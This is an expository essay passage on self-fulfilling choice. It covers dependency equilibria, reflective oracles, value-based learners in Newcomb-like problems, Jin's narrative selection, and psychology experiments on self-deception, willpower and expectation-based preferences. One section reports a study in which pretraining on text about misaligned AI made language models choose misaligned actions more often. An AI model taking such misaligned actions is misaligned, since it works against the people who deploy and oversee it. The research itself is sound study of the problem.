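Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibria* inspired these definitions. A dependency equilibrium is a joint distribution over all the players' acts in which every act with positive probability is at least as good as any alternative, given what the distribution implies about the other players' acts. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose both twins cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/8. Then x is 3/4 and y is 1/4, so cooperation and defection are both worth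 1.5, and the distribution is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation with probability 1 is also a dependency equilibrium, because it is the limit of distributions in which the twins almost always both cooperate and otherwise both defect.

Two players who randomise separately can't produce the 3/8 distribution, because their acts would be independent. Meulemans and colleagues show that every dependency equilibrium becomes an embedded equilibrium if the players first receive private messages. A device draws a pair of acts from the distribution and sends each player only its own act. Each player follows its message. It uses the distribution to work out what the other player would do if it chose a different act.

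### An agent among its own hypotheses

The theorem's harder requirement is that the agent's hypotheses include the truth, which economists call having a *grain of truth*. The true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its hypotheses. Suppose Ann and Bob each list the policies the other might have, then work out their own best policy. If Ann's policy isn't on Bob's list, we can add it. But this changes Bob's beliefs and perhaps his best policy, which may then be missing from Ann's list. Listing every computable universe doesn't help, because an agent that reasons about all of them isn't computable.

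A *reflective oracle* avoids this problem. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if no. Any definite answer would be wrong, as with the self-referring sentence in FixDT, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such oracles exist as mathematical objects. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a set of universes that includes every computable universe as well as those containing agents that reason about the whole set.

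The oracle makes mutual prediction consistent, but there can still be several fixed points. For example, if a program asks the same question but outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, the oracle can consistently assign probability 0, 1/2 or 1 to the program outputting 1. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions. They leave open whether there is only one for a given prior.

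### Learning the value of acts instead of policies

Many practical learning systems keep a running estimate of how much reward each act brings and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied how such *value-based* learners behave when rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as on its act.

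The motivating example is a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on random days. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so careful driving does well. But once they know that this type of car is always careful, they start cutting it off. The manufacturer needed to know the effect of always driving carefully, but the experiment only measured the effect of driving carefully on days that other drivers couldn't identify.

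Bell and colleagues proved that any policy a value-based learner settles on is ratifiable, provided that the learner eventually takes only the acts it rates highest and that its estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on. If some other act were better under that policy, the learner would eventually rate that act higher and switch to it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, where p is the learner's probability of taking only that box, and the other box always holds 5. At any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner can settle only on always taking both. That policy earns 5, while always taking only the opaque box would earn 10.

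A learner that stops exploring may keep taking one box and earning 10. It has accurate estimates only for the acts it keeps taking, so it never finds out that taking both boxes would pay more.

With the friendly predictor, the learner's possible resting points are the three familiar ones, at p = 0, 2/3 and 1. Forced exploration again helps little if the predictor can't foresee individual experiments and fills A with probability p. A learner that takes A 90% of the time then finds A worth $90 on average and B $20, and it would need to try B more than a third of the time to reach B's basin of attraction. If the predictor foresees every act, the first experiment with B yields $200 and the learner soon switches to B.

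Another common type of learner chooses almost at random at first and becomes more decisive as a setting called the temperature falls. With the friendly predictor, it starts near p = 1/2, where B is worth more, so it ends at B if its estimates stay accurate as p changes. This is a good result, but it comes from B being worth more at the starting point, not from B's higher payoff as a policy. In the earlier variant where the predictor also puts $150 in A whenever it foresees B, A is worth more at p = 1/2, so the same learner would end at A with $100.

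Bell and colleagues ran such learners on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In at least 20,000 runs at each cooling speed, the learners reliably found this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate had a clear kink at the speed where temperature falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds.

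A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards change smoothly with the policy, but learners can't always reach it. An agent that always favours one act, apart from occasional exploration, can't settle in the original Death in Damascus, where the only ratifiable policy is an even split. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy repels learners of the cooling type, and proved that these learners almost surely never settle. In rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores −10, a win scores 1 and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities, five simulated learners kept switching between acts in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect the cycling never stops, but have no proof.

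If a learner keeps switching between acts in stable proportions, and its policy is nearly deterministic at each moment, then provably each of those acts must pay the same when the learner always chooses it. With the friendly predictor, always choosing one act pays $100 and always choosing the other pays $200, so this kind of learner can't divide its time between A and B in the long run.

One remedy is to learn the value of whole policies. A learner that committed to each box long enough to see what the commitment earned would compare $100 with $200 and choose B. This agrees with evidential decision theory, and Bell and colleagues cite earlier proofs that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. This approach is difficult because there are far more policies than acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case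 Robustness* (2026) follows the suggestion to evaluate policies more directly, with an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems that plans for the lowest expected reward its uncertainty allows.

### When several explanations fit the data

A learner stuck at A can explain its experience in many ways, and the implications for B differ between explanations. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) asks which explanation a Bayesian agent comes to believe when all fit equally well. The results also cover agents with wrong models, for whom no explanation is true and several may be equally close to the truth.

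In Jin's main example, a worker with a stagnant career has two ways to explain it. She may have no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference. Or she may have some ability that her circumstances exactly cancel out. Let q be her ability and c her circumstances, both between 0 and 1, and let d be a constant between 0 and 1. The misfit between her model and the data is:

K = ½ × q² × ((c − d)² + (q − c)²)

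The misfit is zero along the line q = 0, whatever c is, and at the single point q = c = d, so the first explanation requires one exact coincidence and the second requires two. After n observations, values whose misfit is below roughly 1/n are still plausible to the worker. These values fill an area proportional to 1/√n around the line, but only 1/n around the point. The odds on the second explanation therefore fall about tenfold each time the data increase a hundredfold, and the worker ends up blaming herself even though both explanations fit equally well.

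Jin proves that this holds in general. The agent's belief concentrates on the explanations around which the well-fitting region shrinks most slowly as the required fit gets tighter. The *local learning coefficient* measures this rate. Explanations receive more belief if they need fewer coincidences and if each coincidence can be slightly off without spoiling the fit. Bayesian updating has this effect for any smooth prior that rules nothing out, so the agent doesn't need a built-in preference for simplicity.

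If the agent's acts affect its data, any act it repeats forever must be a *singular equilibrium*, meaning a best reply to some belief concentrated on these favoured explanations. This is narrower than subjective equilibrium because it excludes off-path beliefs that depend on unnecessary coincidences. Jin also shows that learning converges to an act from every prior that leans towards that act's favoured explanations exactly when the act satisfies a stricter version of the definition. Sometimes no singular equilibrium exists, and then the agent's acts cycle forever. This can happen even if the agent's model contains the truth, though only for true values to which its prior gave probability zero.

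The restriction doesn't prevent the agent from getting stuck at A. Suppose the agent treats the average payoffs of A and B as two unknown numbers. Taking A reveals A's payoff, but every possible payoff of B then fits equally well and requires the same single coincidence, so the agent keeps its initial opinion of B. Jin's theorem rules out contrived reasons for staying at A, but the agent can still stay there out of ordinary pessimism about B.

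### Training language models on text about AI

Language models learn by predicting text, and some of that text describes how AI systems behave. If a model then acts as it predicts an AI system would, those descriptions could become true because the model learned from them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on data containing different amounts of discussion of well-behaved and badly behaved AI, and measured how often each model chose a misaligned action.

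Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI to the training data made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. The usual further training that turns a model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them. Because the researchers controlled the training data, the differences are good evidence that text about AI in that data affects how a model behaves.

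The experiment tests how expectations affect models' behaviour, but not how that behaviour affects the expectations of later models, which learn from what people write about earlier ones. The researchers wrote or selected the documents themselves, so the models' behaviour had no effect on the next round of training. For good and bad behaviour each to be self-sustaining, both effects would have to be strong. If most writing about AI is fiction and warnings that people would produce however models behaved, there may be only one stable outcome.

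## What people do when their choices tell them about themselves

People also treat their own choices as evidence about themselves and sometimes choose an act because it would be good news. An evidential reasoner does this on principle, and two experiments by the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky suggest that ordinary people do it without noticing.

### Improving a medical result

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could stand. The researchers then told them that people have one of two types of heart, one of which leads to more illness and an earlier death. Some students heard that the healthier type makes people tolerate cold better after exercise, and the others heard that it makes people tolerate cold less well. All the students then exercised and repeated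 the cold-water test.

Most students changed how long they kept an arm in cold water, in whichever direction indicated a healthy heart. Doing so couldn't change the type of heart they had, so they gained only a better test result.

When the researchers asked the students whether they had changed their times on purpose, 29 denied it and nine admitted it. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), 60% of the deniers believed they had the healthier heart, compared with 20% of those who admitted trying. The comparison is weak because 20% of nine is only about two people. Tversky told the Stanford University News Service that denying the attempt is "an essential step to making the inference that you are in better health".

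This is an example of the tickle defence in real people. If a student knows she held on because she wanted a good result, that motive explains the extra seconds and screens them off from the condition of her heart. The nine who admitted trying seem to have understood this, but only after they had acted. The others could still take the result as good news because they didn't recognise their motive.

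Quattrone and Tversky thought that many deniers also unconsciously believed they had tried to shift their times. Mele (1998) argues in *Real Self-Deception* that the results can be explained without this second belief. A woman might go to law school because she wants her parents' love, while believing she simply wants to be a lawyer. Similarly, a student could hold on longer because she wants a healthy heart, without believing at any level that she was trying to.

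Later experiments found the same pattern with other traits. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, told women that pain tolerance indicated how good their skin would be in future. The women changed their tolerance to get the better forecast, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. A second experiment, in which success at finding hidden pictures supposedly indicated self-control, gave similar results.

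The effect seems to require some uncertainty. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer asked participants to track a dot as fast as they could, after telling them that speed indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence. Participants deceived themselves when the feedback on their speed used vague terms, but not when it gave precise values.

### Voting as news about other voters

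In the second 1984 experiment, 315 undergraduates imagined supporting one of two parties in a fictional country. Each party had four million supporters, and another four million voters were independent. Some students read that the independents would decide the election, because both parties' supporters would turn out at the same rate. The others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the higher turnout would win.

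A single vote has the same causal effect in both cases, but more students said they would vote when turnout among supporters was decisive. In that case, a student's decision to vote is encouraging evidence that people like her will vote too. If it raises her estimate of her party's turnout by one percentage point, she expects 40,000 more votes, although her own vote adds only one.

The result is weaker evidence for evidential reasoning than the cold-water study. The students who read the turnout theory were also more likely to think their decision would affect other supporters. If they really believed this, they were reasoning causally from a false belief. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of graduate students' notes, also objects that people may not vote as they say they would on a hypothetical questionnaire.

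### Self-signalling

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec turned the cold-water result into a model of choice called *self-signalling*. It applies when a person cares about one of her traits, can't observe it by introspection, and can learn about it from what she does. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, write the value of an act x as:

V(x) = u(x, t) + λ × Σ v(s) × P(s | x)

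Here t is the person's actual trait, which affects her choice even though she can't observe it. The first term is the ordinary value of the act. In the second, v(s) is how pleased she would be to learn that her trait is s, P(s | x) is the probability she gives to s after seeing herself do x, and λ is how much she cares about such news.

The model requires a rule for what the agent infers from her act. Under the *face-value* rule, she assumes that she acted only for the ordinary value, so she takes flattering acts as sincere. Under the *rational* rule, she knows that she likes good news about herself and takes this into account when interpreting her act.

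People sometimes make reassuring claims about themselves even when they know the claims prove nothing. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student who had little to show for six years' work but announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend told her with a smile that she would never finish it, she threw her sherry at him. She may have believed her announcement, or she may have known that it proved nothing but felt unable to say "I won't finish" because that would have been entirely convincing.

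An experiment tested the model on 85 students at Princeton. The students classified 100 Korean characters, which they couldn't read, as more male-like or more female-like, earning two cents each time they matched the majority view of an earlier group. Later they classified the same characters in a different order, but also had to guess whether each one would be male or female before seeing it. A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a character she had previously called female could admit that her guess was wrong or decide that the character looked male after all. Changing her classification couldn't make her guess correct, and it would probably cost her two cents.

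Some students could win a $40 bonus for being among the three best guessers, and others for being among the three best classifiers.

| Bonus for | Changed the original classification when the guess contradicted it | Changed it when the guess agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 40% | 22% |
| Guessing | 49% | 16% |

The last column shows how often students changed their minds for other reasons. The gap between the columns is much larger with the guessing bonus, so the students fooled themselves more when they had more reason to want their guesses to be right. Confidence was highest among students who fooled themselves moderately.

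The experiment is good evidence that people pay for flattering news. But in Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's design, optimism couldn't improve anyone's real chances, so the experiment doesn't test beliefs that make themselves true.

### "I resist" and "I give in"

People's beliefs about their own willpower plausibly depend on their choices. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) model people who remember what they did but not exactly how they felt at the time, so they infer their willpower from their past acts. A lapse then becomes a precedent that weakens later self-restraint.

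A simplified example shows how two opposite beliefs can each sustain themselves. A former smoker doesn't know whether she is strong-willed or weak-willed, and starts out thinking the two are equally likely. Refusing a cigarette causes her 1 unit of discomfort if she is strong and 3 if she is weak. She would value certainty that she is strong 8 units more than certainty that she is weak, and for beliefs in between, the value rises in proportion to the probability she assigns to being strong. She also knows that she likes good news about herself.

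Suppose she expects to refuse whether she is strong or weak. She then learns nothing new from refusing, but she would take smoking as proof of weakness. She would lose 8 × 0.5 = 4 units from that, so even if she is weak, she puts up with the discomfort and refuses. Now suppose she expects to give in whatever her willpower, and would dismiss a refusal as a fluke. Neither act would change her opinion of herself, so refusing would bring only discomfort, and she smokes. Both expectations come true, and both depend on an off-path belief, which is what she would conclude about herself from the act she doesn't choose.

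The first pattern also depends on her initial confidence. If s is her starting probability of being strong, she loses 8s by lapsing, so she always refuses only if s is at least 37.5%. If s is 20% and she would still take a lapse as proof of weakness, the weak-willed version of her refuses about 42% of the time. At that rate, a refusal raises her confidence to 37.5%, just enough to make up for the discomfort. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, too, self-control increases with self-confidence. It decreases if outside constraints controlled the person's earlier behaviour, presumably because people learn little about themselves from acts they had no choice about.

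People can make a rule too strict because they fear what a lapse would prove. Bénabou and Tirole use this fear to explain miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. *A Response to Prelec* compares a former smoker considering a single cigarette with a Calvinist considering a single sin. Either act would be pleasant in itself but bad news. In a 1985 article, Tversky and Quattrone suggested that a Calvinist may have a stronger motive for good works than a Catholic, because one sin is enough to show that a Calvinist is not among the chosen.

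### Ainslie's personal rules

The psychiatrist George Ainslie gives a related account in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), but in his version a choice is evidence about the person's future choices and need not reveal a fixed trait. He calls the process recursive self-prediction. A person predicts how she will behave from what she is doing now, and the prediction changes what she does.

Ainslie starts from evidence that people discount the near future steeply and the distant future much less. Suppose a person divides the value of anything by 1 plus the number of days until she gets it. Smoking tonight is worth 6 to her. Waking up tomorrow without having smoked will be worth 10 to her then, but tonight she values it at 5, so she prefers to smoke. But tonight she also values tomorrow evening's cigarette at 3 and waking up the following morning without having smoked it at 3.33, so she would like to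 resist tomorrow.

Resisting on all of the next nine evenings is worth about 3.6 more to her now than smoking on all of them. Let g be the probability she thinks she has of resisting on each of those evenings if she resists tonight, minus the probability if she smokes tonight. For tonight alone, resisting is worth 1 less to her than smoking, but she expects 3.6g more from the next nine evenings if she resists, so resisting is worthwhile if g is above about 0.28.

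If she expects to keep resisting until her first lapse and to smoke every evening after it, g is 1 and she resists. If she expects to smoke every evening whatever she does tonight, g is 0 and she smokes. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. The gap g plays the same role as the gap between the two conditional probabilities in the twin prisoner's dilemma, with her later selves in place of the twin. But her later selves will remember tonight's choice, so it can also influence theirs, and that influence could give a causal reasoner a reason to resist too.

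The rule is vulnerable to exceptions. If tonight is her birthday, she may decide that smoking tonight is not evidence of what she will do on ordinary evenings, so g falls close to zero and she can smoke without giving up the rule. If she finds too many exceptions, she stops believing in the rule. Ainslie uses this to explain why people prefer clear limits, such as never drinking, to vague ones, such as drinking moderately.

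Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) found that students were more willing to wait for larger rewards when they chose for a whole series of occasions at once. Willingness to wait also increased, though by less, when the experimenters suggested to students that their present choice indicated their later ones. These results give some support to the role Ainslie gives to g, but they don't show that one person could settle into either of two stable habits.

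### A plan worth carrying out once expected

An expectation can also come true by changing what a person wants. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006), people compare what they get with what they recently expected to get, and feel losses more strongly than gains. A *personal equilibrium* is a plan that a person wants to carry out if she expects to carry it out.

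Suppose a coat is worth $100 to a shopper and its price is p. Her gain-loss weight is 1, so each gain compared with her expectations adds its full amount to her satisfaction. Her loss aversion is 2, so each loss subtracts twice its amount. She counts gains and losses in the coat separately from those in money.

If she expects to buy the coat, buying it brings no surprises and is worth 100 − p. Leaving without it saves p, which she also feels as a gain of p, but she has already counted the spending in her plan. Measured from no purchase, leaving is therefore worth:

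0 + p − 2 × 100 = p − 200

She buys if 100 − p is at least p − 200, which means a price of up to $150. If she expects not to buy, leaving is worth 0. Buying is worth 100 − p, plus a gain of 100 for the coat, minus a loss of 2p for the money:

(100 − p) + 100 − 2p = 200 − 3p

She leaves without the coat if this is zero or less, which happens when the price is at least $66.67. Both plans are therefore self-consistent at prices from $66.67 to $150.

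| Price | Expects to buy: value of buying | Expects to buy: value of leaving | Expects to leave: value of buying | Expects to leave: value of leaving | Self-consistent plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 40 | −140 | 20 | 0 | Buy |
| $80 | 20 | −120 | −40 | 0 | Both |
| $120 | −20 | −80 | −160 | 0 | Both |
| $160 | −60 | −40 | −280 | 0 | Leave |

At $120, a shopper who expects to buy the coat does so, although she would have been better off never expecting to. At $80, a shopper who expects to leave without the coat passes up a gain of $20.

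Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people choose the best of these plans, which they call the *preferred personal equilibrium*. Buying as planned is worth 100 − p and leaving as planned is worth 0, so the shopper buys only at prices up to $100, just as she would if she had no feelings about gains and losses. Choosing the best plan is like choosing the best fixed point in FixDT, although here the belief changes her tastes and is not evidence about anything hidden.

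The range of prices with two equilibria depends on the model's assumptions. In an example from Columbia University lecture slides, shoppers care only about gains and losses, and the same loss aversion would give a range of $50 to $200. Kőszegi and Rabin found that the multiple equilibria disappear if the shopper is uncertain enough about the price, because she then can't firmly expect either to buy or not to buy.

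### Do expectations change what people choose?

Two studies published in 2011 supported the idea that expectations affect tastes. Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster gave students a mug and told them they would have either a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. Students with the lower chance, who had more reason to expect to keep the mug, were more likely to choose to keep it. In a second experiment, students with a high chance of getting a mug for free demanded 20–30% more money to sell it than students with a low chance.

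Johannes Abeler and colleagues paid 120 students to count zeros in tables of digits for as long as they liked. Each student had a 50% chance of receiving what they had earned and a 50% chance of receiving a fixed amount. If students dislike getting less than they expected, they have a reason to keep their earnings close to the fixed amount. Students whose fixed amount was €3 stopped after earning about €7.40 on average, and those whose fixed amount was €7 stopped after earning about €9.20. In both groups, the most common stopping point was exactly the fixed amount.

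Replications have been less encouraging. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 economics experiments with larger samples. Eleven gave a statistically significant result in the original direction, but the zero-counting and mug-pricing studies did not, although the mug-pricing study came very close to significance. Ori Heffetz and John List (2014) varied both which item people received and how likely they were to keep it. Receiving an item made people prefer it, but the likelihood of keeping it made little difference.

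One possible explanation is that people differ. Lorenz Goette, Charles Sprenger and colleagues measured each person's attitude to gains and losses before changing their expectations, and found that people with different attitudes responded differently. Averaging over everyone can therefore hide the effect.

These differences would also change which plans are self-consistent. If the shopper felt losses only half as strongly as gains, neither buying nor leaving would be a self-consistent plan at prices between $75 and about $133. Whichever the shopper expected to do, the other would look better, as in Death in Damascus.

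### Which plan people end up with

The 2011 experiments test whether expectations affect choices, but they provide little evidence about which of two self-consistent plans a person adopts. A student with only a 10% chance of being allowed to swap a mug has to expect at least a 90% chance of keeping it, whatever she plans to do. Because the researchers fixed most of her expectation, the test is cleaner, but she has almost no choice between equilibria.

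Ordinary purchases may not reveal the answer either. Suppose the shopper thinks she will buy the coat with probability q. Buying then looks better to her if q is above (3p − 200)/(100 + p). This threshold is about 22% at a price of $80, exactly 50% at $100 and about 73% at $120. A shopper who starts at 50% and gradually shifts towards the act that looks better will therefore buy below $100 and leave above it. She makes the same choices as someone who picks the best plan, even though she never compares the two plans.

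To tell these shoppers apart, an experimenter would have to make people confident that they will buy at a price such as $120, and then let them decide freely. Someone who follows the preferred personal equilibrium would leave without buying, while someone whose deliberation starts from her expectation would buy. The test would work only for people whose expectations affect their tastes. For everyone else, buying and leaving are both self-consistent plans only at $100, where they are worth the same.
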